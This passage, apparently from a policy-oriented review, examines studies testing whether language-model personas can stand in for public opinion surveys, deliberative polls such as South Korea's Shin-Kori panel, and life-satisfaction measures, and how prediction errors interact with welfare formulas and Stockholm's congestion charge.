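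Jang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the error. Neither using the original questionnaire nor making the answers more random helped. On the seven questions they could compare, the error was 31 points with the original questionnaire and 29 with two options. With no persona, the average error was 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, and adding life stories didn't reduce it further. A persona can change the answers a lot without making them accurate. On whether to spend limited climate money first on protection from floods and heat or on renewable energy, 1% of answers favoured protection without a persona and 97% did with the full one, compared with 70% of the public.

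All six models were off by 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than half of the 110 pairs. The team did not ask any model directly for percentages, the method that beat personas in the American tests by Gong and colleagues. These errors are therefore evidence against personas more than against language models in general.

### A debate in which nobody hears anybody

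For the second test, the team simulated a debate among six personas, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent (a model speaking as one persona) read the whole discussion so far and added two to four sentences. The agents privately answered the original question again before the debate and after each round.

The transcripts look like good discussions. Agents responded to one another more as the rounds went on, and the average number of distinct reasons each had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1. Nearly half of the agents changed sides.

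In the control, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke for the same number of rounds, but each saw only its own earlier words. If agents change sides because others persuade them, the monologues should end with a different split of opinion than the deliberations. The table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured the first option at the end, compared with three at the start.

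| Question | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Tougher penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Flood and heat protection or renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans or reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |

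In most rooms, the agents moved to the side that most personas had chosen in the survey, whether or not other agents were present. This also explains why about half of them changed sides, because when a room starts split three to three and ends unanimous, exactly half its agents have switched.

The other agents had some influence. Debate and monologue results differed by about a third of an agent per room more than two runs of the same monologue did. On the penalties question, where the personas were most divided, the extra difference was 1.2 agents. Debate may matter more when a model has no strong default answer, though one question is weak evidence for this.

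A single line in the prompt had a much larger effect. Agents normally began speaking without any reminder of the side they had chosen. When the researchers added a reminder before the first round, the share of agents who changed sides fell from 48% to zero with GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% with the other models. A ministry that used such a simulation to estimate how many people a debate would persuade could get an answer of about half or none, depending on whether the prompt included the reminder.

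Jang and colleagues' control shows that changes of position in a simulated debate are not evidence of persuasion. People also change their minds by thinking alone, but the study had no comparison group of humans talking to themselves, so it can't measure how much of the change in a real debate comes from other people.

A convincing transcript isn't evidence that agents were persuaded. Two other language models graded the discussions. On every measure except appeals to the common good, rooms where no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as rooms where many did. The grades are rough, because two human annotators agreed only weakly with the models and with each other about how well agents justified their views.

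### What the Shin-Kori panel decided

The third test used a real decision. In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, halted construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete. After a backlash, his government left the decision on whether to finish them to a deliberative poll. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and invited 500 of those willing to take part. Over 33 days, the panel received a 70-page book, eleven online lectures and answers from experts on both sides, and then met for three days.

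*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that 59.5% of the 471 people who finished voted to resume construction. In the same survey, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted more. Inferring the panel's preferred energy policy from its vote on the reactors would therefore have given the wrong answer. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) interprets the two results as a practical compromise by people who wanted less nuclear power but did not think the country could replace it immediately.

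Jang and colleagues measure opinion as the share of people who favoured resuming, counting only those who had chosen a side. It was 57.0% before the panel received any information, 59.3% after the reading and lectures, and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. This share changed little, but the shares of the whole panel changed a great deal, because 35.8% were undecided at the start and only 3.3% at the end.

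| | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| After the meeting | 57.2% | 39.5% | 3.3% |

Much of this happened during the meeting. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that about 130 people were undecided at the start and about 13 at the end.

Even these figures show only the net change, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure these individual changes with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of participants' opinions before and after a discussion. If everyone moves the same distance towards resuming, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1. If some supporters and opponents switch sides, the average may not change, but the correlation falls. A simulation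 should reproduce these changes in order too, but Jang and colleagues had individual answers only from the first survey, so they could compare only totals after that.

### The same poll with 498 agents

The team built 498 agents from records in that first survey, choosing records to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The figures are the shares of agents that favored resuming construction, counting only those that chose a side.

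| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

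Only Claude Haiku 5.5's initial answers were within sampling error of the panel's. Information made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the answers of five of the six models less favourable. All six models ended with a majority for halting, the opposite of the panel's recommendation, although GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny.

Their final errors ranged from 10 to 29 points. Guessing 50% would have been off by 9 points, and repeating the panel's first survey would have been off by 2. When the researchers reminded agents of their respondent's real first answer, the final shares came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the same side as that answer and so in effect repeated the first survey.

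With "undecided" as a third option, the models left between 11% and 67% of agents undecided at the start. GPT-4.1-mini's 37% was very close to the real 35.8%. After the debate, between 0% and 27% of agents were still undecided, so the models did reproduce people making up their minds, but they were much less accurate about which side people chose.

The models did better on group differences than they had on the eight policy questions. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points, each model put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, and two models were right every time. These personas, unlike the earlier ones, included party, and nuclear power is a partisan issue in South Korea. But the estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

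What the models remembered about the real case can't explain their failure. All six knew that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, and said so when the researchers asked directly. Replacing the reactors' name with an invented one moved three models further from the panel and none more than 2 points closer. With the invented name, GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%. The real name may have helped, in which case these models would do even worse on a project they had never heard of.

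The team also tested how agents respond to other people's arguments by showing each agent a statement against its current position and varying only the supposed speaker. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the prompt presented the statement as their own last remark, 75% when it named no speaker, 34% when the speaker was an expert and 18% when it was another participant. The other models gave broadly similar results. Participants in a real assembly get most of their arguments from experts and one another, so a simulation in which agents discount both misses much of how an assembly works.

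### How much the design explains

The simulated meeting involved far less information and discussion than the real one. The agents read two paragraphs instead of a book, and each spoke no more than twelve sentences. The real panel had four rounds of expert presentations, hour-long group discussions and questions to experts. According to Participedia, many participants complained that even this left too little time for discussion.

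The models also ran with reasoning mode off, so they answered without working through the question first, and most were small, cheap versions. A stronger model that reasoned through the full book might come closer to the panel. But a longer meeting would not fix the errors in the first column of the table, because they arose before the agents had read or discussed anything.

This was also a single poll, and in others opinion has moved against nuclear power. Matsui (2020) describes a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. Models that drift towards opposing nuclear power might have looked quite accurate there. The Shin-Kori result is good evidence that these simulations can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that they always err against nuclear power.

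### Stronger models and other assemblies

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, some with reasoning on. It compared 1,980 runs, each with five agents, to human data from citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a control.

On the quality of discussion, the models scored 2.94 out of 4 and people in a European deliberative poll scored 2.98. The more demanding measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which captures whether people who see the issues similarly also want similar policies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, C is the correlation between their ratings and P the correlation between their rankings. Then

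index = 1 − 2 × (average of |C − P| over all pairs).

If a pair has C = 0.6 and P = 0.2, its index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If discussion raises P to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people can still disagree about what to do and have a high index, as long as their disagreement fits their different views of the considerations.

Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by 0.029 in the model groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, though the 95% interval for the model groups included zero. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, this pattern is suggestive at best.

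The five agents' answers started only about a third as far apart as those of real participants. This is unsurprising because the main runs used no personas and most groups were five copies of one model. Mixing models from different companies widened the gap slightly. Flechtner also stresses that discussion brought people closer together and pushed the agents further apart, but both changes were small, at about 6% of the starting distance for people and 4% to 6% for the agents.

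Some of the shortfall could also come from the prompt, which showed the agents their earlier answers before they took the final survey. Jang and colleagues found that reminding agents of their position can almost entirely stop them from changing it.

In a smaller trial, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' opinions. The agents' opinions then started further apart than real people's, but the index still did not improve. Every group had one agent from each of five clusters, regardless of cluster size. On one energy topic, three of the clusters together contained only 5 of the 29 participants, so three of the five agents held rare views. The prompt also told agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently", even though the trial was testing whether they would change their minds.

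Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, avoided the reminder problem by never showing agents their earlier answers. They used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, and gave a balanced briefing to personas matching those voters. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 among the real participants, on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1 and barely changed with DeepSeek V3. It fell by 1.0 to 1.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, five to seven times as much as among people.

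GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on 12 of 47 policy questions and on 4 of the 5 questions about the other party. Wali and Tayyab conclude that models fall back on stereotypes of partisans instead of responding to the briefing. But when they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change that deliberation produced in people. This complicates their conclusion, because part of any measured change may come simply from putting more text before the question.

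When Gemini was asked to reason step by step, its answers no longer shifted in the wrong direction on any question, but they still shifted more than five times as far as people's did. Adding a simulated discussion improved GPT-5.1's results but made Gemini's exaggeration much worse. These results don't identify a set-up that governments, or developers who would train models on the verdicts of simulated assemblies, could trust without checking it against a real panel.

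### Debates as a source of arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments and perspectives rather than to predict what the public would decide. By the third round, about three quarters of GPT-6-sol's agents had given reasons for both sides. Flechtner also accepts using models to summarise material or prompt people to consider what they have missed, as long as people still do the deliberating.

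Mistakes are easier to catch in this more modest use, because a reader can recognise a bad argument but can't tell whether an estimate of 44% is right just by looking at it. Readers can't easily notice a missing argument, though, and models that give such similar answers may well leave out the same ones.

The real Shin-Kori panel offers a way to test this. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) analyses what participants wrote when the final survey asked what the government should do after either decision. They mentioned local residents, businesses and land 189 times, more than any other topic except nuclear power and renewable energy. Many wanted compensation or better safety measures for residents, a subject that the book and lectures had barely mentioned. Kim and Yim attribute this to a speech just before the survey about the hardships of people living near reactors. That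 is plausible, but the question about halting construction also invites people to think about who would lose out.

Researchers could give a model the panel's original materials and count how many of the participants' concerns its agents raise. Jang and colleagues could not test their proposal this way because they had no data on real people's arguments. A fair test would also include a single prompt asking for the best arguments on each side, since the debate may add little beyond extra computation. Agents in the sealed monologues justified their views at least as well as agents in the debates did.

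## Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Some governments look at how satisfied people are with their lives, as well as asking what they think of a policy. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can count a rise in life satisfaction among the benefits of a project. This requires survey data, which many poorer countries rarely collect. A language model that could estimate life satisfaction from facts a government already holds would be useful there.

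In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions. They picked 1,000 respondents at random from each of 64 countries and wrote a short profile of each one. Each profile named the person's country and drew on up to 46 facts about their background, income, health, religion, values and trust in institutions. The models then predicted how satisfied the person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10.

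This test was easier than the intended use in one important way. A government may know people's ages and jobs, but it doesn't know how much freedom they feel they have or whether they trust the press. If it could ask them dozens of survey questions, it could also ask how satisfied they are.

### Errors for individuals

The team tested four models, all well behind today's best. The averages and standard deviations in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025).

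| | Average score | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 7.01 | 2.28 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 | between 1.57 and 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |

GPT and Llama estimated the overall average almost exactly. Gemma's estimate was a full point too low, which probably explains much of its larger error.

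As a baseline, the team fitted a linear regression to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 20%. Its mean absolute error was 1.37 points. A lasso, a type of regression that drops weak predictors, did equally well. A simpler baseline is to guess the average for everyone. If the distribution were bell-shaped, the mean absolute error of that guess would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or roughly 1.8 points here. By that estimate, GPT and Llama improved on the guess about half as much as the regression did, and Gemma hardly improved on it at all.

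The regression was fitted to the real ratings of about 51,000 people, including people from the countries it was tested on. A government without a survey would not have ratings from its own people, so a regression fitted only to data from other countries would be a fairer comparison for the language models.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that the 0.43-point gap between Gemma and the regression is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. The gap still matters for national averages because individual errors within a country were often in the same direction and so would not fully cancel out.

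The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and smallest for those between 6 and 8. The regression had the same weakness, but less severely. A method that rarely predicts anything far from 7 will miss by about 5 points when someone's real score is 2. If a ministry used Llama's predictions to offer help to everyone with a predicted score of 4 or less, very few people would qualify, because a score of 4 is nearly 3 standard deviations below the average in those predictions, compared with 1.3 in the real data.

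The survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, but the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10. This mismatch may have added a little to the errors. It is unlikely to explain why the predictions for dissatisfied people were too high, because a scale that starts at 0 should lower those predictions.

### Income, freedom and education

The team ran the same regression on the real scores and on the predicted scores to find out which traits the predictions depended on. Each comparison holds the other recorded traits constant.

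| Trait | Relation to real life satisfaction | Relation in the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling free to choose | Strongly positive | Too weak |
| Household income | Steeply positive | Too flat |
| Education | Weak or flat | Strongly positive |
| Believing democracy is important | Modest | Too strong |
| Unemployment | Negative | Too negative |
| Poor health | Negative | Too negative |

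In every row but education, the models got the direction right but the size wrong. This matters for identifying which groups are worse off, because the models would overestimate the life satisfaction of educated people with little money and little control over their lives.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models give education too much weight because people so often write about it as a mark of success. Another possibility is that the models learned a relation that is true on average but disappears once other traits are held constant, as GPT-3.5 did with age and feelings towards the Democratic Party. Educated people tend to have better jobs, higher incomes and better health. If a model attributes to education the satisfaction that goes with income, it will give education too much weight and income too little, as these models do.

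Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in countries with a low Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. All four models predicted almost the same slope everywhere, so they understated the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor people in less developed countries and overstated it in more developed ones.

Newer evidence on what people value is more encouraging. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they preferred. The model's valuations of several features, such as income or working conditions, were similar to those implied by people's choices. The model's choices were also a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's were.

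A model could win that last comparison without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two lives. A model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

The two studies also measure different things. HM Treasury warns that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Language models learn from what people write, including a great deal about what they want, so they could predict well which life someone would choose and still misjudge how satisfied people living that life are. The Americans in the newer study were also from a rich country with a lot of text online, where the older models had done relatively well.

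### Countries that look too similar

People in some countries are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. After accounting for income, health, employment and other traits, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were among the highest, and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were the lowest.

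The models predicted life satisfaction within half a point of the United States for most countries, and Llama's predictions were within about 0.2. The models placed the three Latin American countries level with the United States or below it, and the three lowest countries only modestly below. The predictions were this close together even though every profile named the country. A development agency that used them to decide where to work would see little difference between countries that are actually up to 3 points apart.

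The part of the error that personal traits could explain was larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. The team attributes this to training data, because people in richer, better-connected countries write most of the text on the internet. That is plausible, but the countries with larger errors may also have more people who are very dissatisfied, in which case any method that predicts scores near the average would make larger errors there. Checking whether the regression's errors also grow in these countries would help separate the two explanations.

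### Invented causes of happiness

The team suspected that the models estimate what makes people satisfied from how similar things sound, and designed an experiment to test this. They invented factors with no known relation to life satisfaction and used OpenAI's o3 model to write fake research papers about them. In one scenario, the papers reported that listening to unicorn voices raises life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and that having a dinosaur companion lowers it by the same amount.

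They then arranged seven statements in order of similarity in meaning, as measured by another OpenAI model:

1. Listen to unicorn voices daily
2. Hear messages from mythical beings
3. Detect whispers from fairy friends
4. Sense the secrets of legendary beings
5. Befriend creatures that speak riddles
6. Keep an ancient dragon as a pet
7. Have a dinosaur companion

The fake papers covered only the unicorn and the dinosaur. The researchers added one of the seven statements to a real respondent's profile and asked the models for a life satisfaction score. They did this for four sets of statements. In separate runs, the models read no papers, papers on unrelated inventions, or papers with the effects reversed.

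With GPT, Gemma and Llama, the predicted scores changed gradually from one end of the list to the other, although the papers did not mention the five statements in between. Reversing the papers reversed the pattern, and the unrelated papers produced no pattern. The pattern was clearest with GPT and Gemma and noisier with Llama. Claude's scores moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish them from its scores without the papers.

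The experiment doesn't really support Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on associations between words instead of understanding concepts. Someone who believed that unicorn voices make people happier could reasonably guess that messages from other mythical beings do too. People also reason from similar cases when they lack better evidence, for instance by expecting a new park to have much the same effect as an old one. The team treats no change as the correct answer for the five statements, but that isn't obvious.

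The experiment shows that most of these models will adjust their estimates to match fake research and extend its conclusions to things the research didn't cover. That could matter for a ministry whose model searches the web before answering. The experiment provides less evidence about why the models gave education too much weight, because it didn't vary what the models had learned about education.

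### A sentence about sub-Saharan Africa

The same responsiveness to new information might also help correct errors. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya were about as satisfied as Americans with similar traits, or more so, but they were much less satisfied. The team added one sentence to the prompt saying that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions.

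Claude then placed all four countries significantly below the United States, and its errors for them fell substantially, though a gap remained. But its errors also changed in five Latin American countries and five others, including Germany and Japan, which the sentence didn't mention. The added fact also changed how much weight Claude gave to individual traits.

The researchers had to know the survey result before they could write that sentence. A government without a survey wouldn't know which correction to make. If it had a reliable national average, it could shift the predictions towards that average instead, the kind of adjustment that worked for Morris and colleagues on American policy questions. A sentence about a whole region also gives a model no information about how Kenya differs from Zimbabwe.

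### A firmer verdict on the same numbers

The team released an earlier version in July 2025 and published the final one in a journal that November. The main error figures are identical, but the final version draws much firmer conclusions. The July version introduces language models as a promising, low-cost alternative to surveys and ends by describing both their promise and limitations. The November version says they are "not valid or ethical substitutes" for asking people, and presents the study as a stress test.

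In July, the team wrote that Claude did not share the other models' strong relation between education and satisfaction, but in the journal version they attribute that relation to language models in general. They also add a limitation that matters a lot for policy. The study compares different people at one time and doesn't test whether models can predict changes in anyone's satisfaction.

The numbers didn't change, so the firmer verdict reflects a different judgement about what they mean. The case against using these four models in place of surveys is strong, but error rates alone can't establish whether using a more accurate model would be unethical.

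### Six newer models

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026), a member of the same team, tested newer models on a larger sample from the same survey, covering 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. This time the prompt told the model to answer as the person would, on the survey's own scale from 1 to 10. The study focused more on spread, or how much people's scores differ, than on average scores.

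The spread of scores matters because groups with the same average can need different policies. If everyone in a poor district scores 5, improving conditions for everyone might be the best response. If half score 2 and half score 8, finding out what has gone wrong for the first half would make more sense.

Among real people, satisfaction rises with household income and its spread mostly falls. In the World Values Survey, people place their household on one of ten income steps within their own country. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of satisfaction within each step, averaged across the steps. The last column shows how much the standard deviation falls per step, as a percentage of that row's average spread.

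| | Spread (points) | Compression | Rise in satisfaction per income step (points) | Fall in spread per income step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 2.17 | – | 0.22 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 0.24 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 0.24 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 0.25 | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 0.28 | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.26 | 4.6% |
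| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 0.26 | 8.7% |

All six models gave people scores that were too similar, and five of them produced less than half the real spread. The four older models had reduced the overall spread by 41% to 53%, so only Gemini looks like an improvement. The comparison is inexact because the two measures of spread differ slightly and the newer profiles left out people's ratings of their own health, which made the task harder.

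The models were much better at identifying which groups' scores vary more. Powdthavee separates this from compression by dividing each group's spread by the average spread for the same source. Suppose the real standard deviations are 3 in a poorer group and 2 in a richer one, and a model's are 1.5 and 1. The model has halved both, but it correctly shows that scores vary 1.5 times as much in the poorer group.

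The spread in life satisfaction on the lowest income step was 45% above average in the real data and 58% above in Claude's predictions. On the seventh step, it was 15% below average in the real data and 17% below in Claude's predictions. The match was worse at the top, where the real spread was about average and Claude's was 22% above. The models also correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among unemployed people, less educated people and people who feel they have little control over their lives. None of the six models matched the real income pattern exactly, and they often predicted too many or too few people with very low or very high scores.

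The older models gave income too little weight, while the newer ones slightly exaggerated the difference between rich and poor. The same model could make both errors, because the comparison for the older models held other traits constant, while this one compares whole income groups, which also differ in employment, education and material hardship. A model that puts too little weight on income and too much on unemployment could get the overall difference about right.

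To test why the spread falls as income rises, Powdthavee changed the profiles of 2,000 people. Giving each person all ten income steps in turn, with everything else the same, raised the satisfaction Claude predicted by 0.15 points per step but didn't make the spread fall steadily. When Powdthavee deleted income from the profiles, the spread still fell across the real income groups at almost the same rate. Gemini and DeepSeek gave similar results, with a somewhat slower fall. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the stated income, and probably arises because the rest of poorer people's profiles vary more.

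Regressions trained on the real ratings also compressed the scores, as the random forest did in the Taiwanese study, and they matched the income pattern no better than DeepSeek or Gemini did. The less a profile explains about satisfaction, the more compression is unavoidable. If it explains 36% of the variance, the most accurate possible guesses have a standard deviation 60% (√0.36) as large as the real one. The other 64% of the variance depends on things the profile doesn't contain, such as a recent bereavement. HM Treasury cites evidence that between a third and a half of the variation in wellbeing is fixed, presumably by people's genes.

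A wider spread isn't always better, because Gemini's scores could vary more either because they reflect differences between people better or because they are more random. Powdthavee collected only one answer per profile and used the companies' default settings, so the study can't separate these explanations.

Well-being also tends to become more equal as countries grow richer, according to research that Powdthavee cites. That supports the other explanation for the older models' larger errors in poor countries, because satisfaction is harder to predict by any method when it varies more from person to person.

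The study also found that the survey recorded nearly identical values for life satisfaction and income step for many Iraqi respondents, which looks more like a data error than a fact about Iraq. The earlier study had used Iraq as one of its main examples of a misjudged country, so some of that apparent error may come from the survey. The models ranked the other 65 countries and territories moderately well by how strongly the spread falls with income, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

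Neither study is a strict out-of-sample test. The researchers kept the life satisfaction answers out of the prompts, but the survey data are public and predate all the newer models, so those models may have been trained on the data. The models may also have learned the income pattern from published research.

### How the welfare formula changes the ranking

Whether compression leads to bad decisions depends on how a government combines people's satisfaction scores. The simplest method is to add them up. What Works Wellbeing (2020) describes this as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable.

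HM Treasury recommends a version of this for British officials. It values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, whether the person starts at 2 or at 8. A programme that raises satisfaction by 0.2 points is therefore worth £2,600 per participant per year. Officials consider the distribution of benefits separately, partly by giving extra weight to money that goes to poorer people. In the guidance's example of a youth programme, each pound of extra income counts as £2.40, but the gain in life satisfaction gets no extra weight. In Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, tells Parliament that this year's update of the main appraisal rules reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing.

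Other formulas give more weight to people who are badly off. One adds the logarithms of the scores, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the scores. Economists call this Nash social welfare. Another, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest score.

The following invented example has five people and two policies. Policy A helps Ada, who is very dissatisfied, while policy B helps three people who are already fairly satisfied.

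| | Real score | Predicted score | Gain from policy A | Gain from policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 8 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The predicted average is exactly right. The mean absolute error is 1.6 points, close to that of GPT and Llama in the 64-country study.

With logarithms, a rise from 2 to 4 is worth ln(4/2), or 0.69, because what counts is the proportional change. On the real scores, the two policies are worth

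A: ln(4/2) = 0.69

B: ln(8/7) + ln(9/8) + ln(9/8) = 0.37

On the predicted scores, they are worth

A: ln(7/5) = 0.34

B: ln(7.5/6.5) + ln(7.5/6.5) + ln(7/6) = 0.44

A government that used this formula should choose A, but the model's predictions would lead it to choose B. The predictions make Ada look much more satisfied than she is, which halves the apparent value of helping her. They also make helping the other three look slightly more valuable. Each of the other formulas gives the same answer on both sets of scores.

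| Formula | Better policy on real scores | Better policy on predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | B | B |
| Sum of logarithms | A | B |
| Lowest score | A | A |

The plain sum always favours B, by 3 points to 2, because starting scores don't affect the value of a gain. The Treasury's method would value B at £39,000 a year and A at £26,000, and compressed predictions would not change those values. If only the lowest score counts, A wins both times, because the model correctly identified Ada as the least satisfied. If it had ranked Ben below her, A would have appeared to do nothing for the worst-off person.

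The example assumes that everyone knows how much each policy raises each person's satisfaction, which is harder to predict than current scores. It also compresses the scores by 76%, more than any model in Powdthavee's study. But if a model kept the five people in the right order and pulled their real scores towards the average, B would start to win at a compression of about 49%. Five of the six newer models compressed scores by more than that. At Gemini's 24%, A would still win.

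A government that chose the plain sum because compression does no harm there would be settling an ethical question on the basis of weaknesses in the data. Someone who thinks that a point matters more to Ada than to Eve has a reason to reject the plain sum however accurate the predictions are. A defender of the plain sum could reply that it often favours dissatisfied people anyway. HM Treasury cites evidence that people with lower wellbeing gain more from cultural activities and green spaces, so a programme for them can have a larger total effect.

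Logarithms have problems too. They treat a rise from 1 to 2 as equal to a rise from 5 to 10, and few people would be sure that their survey answers mean that. On the 0-to-10 scale that British surveys use, the formula also fails when someone answers 0, because zero has no logarithm.

A government that uses such a formula should avoid relying on a single predicted score per person, even when that score is right on average. Suppose a model predicts 5 for someone equally likely to be at 2 or at 8. Raising a score from 5 to 7 is worth 0.34. But raising it from 2 to 4 is worth 0.69 and from 8 to 10 is worth 0.22, so the expected value of helping this person is 0.46. Asking the model for the probability of every possible score would avoid this error, provided the probabilities were accurate for very dissatisfied people.

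## Predicting how people respond once a policy is in force

Most of the tests so far concern what people think, or how satisfied they are, at one moment. A government deciding whether to adopt a policy needs to know its causal effect, which is the difference between how people would feel with the policy and how the same people would feel at the same time without it. A forecast of this effect is harder to check than an election forecast, which can soon be compared with the vote count, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

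Experiments get around this by randomly choosing who receives something, such as a payment or a message, and who doesn't. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. In this invented example, two models predict how a policy would change average life satisfaction.

| | Without the policy | With the policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
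| Model A | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Model B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |

Model A's estimates are both one point too high, so subtracting one from the other still gives the correct change. Model B is never more than 0.3 points off, but its estimates imply that the policy has no effect. Anyone who compared the models with survey averages would pick model B.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In 2002, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. After the election, the Green Party secured a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. From January 2006, drivers paid to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and that September the city narrowly voted to keep the charge.

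*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. These are the shares in favour, leaving out the undecided.

| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 34% | 53% | 65% | 67% | 68% |

A model that matched the 2005 survey exactly would have been 34 points too low as a forecast of opinion in 2011.

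Eliasson finds little support for the usual explanation that the charge worked better than people had expected. People who believed in the benefits were always more supportive of the charge, but by 2010 that belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest can't explain much of the change either, because support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid, and it fell and recovered in the same way among people without cars.

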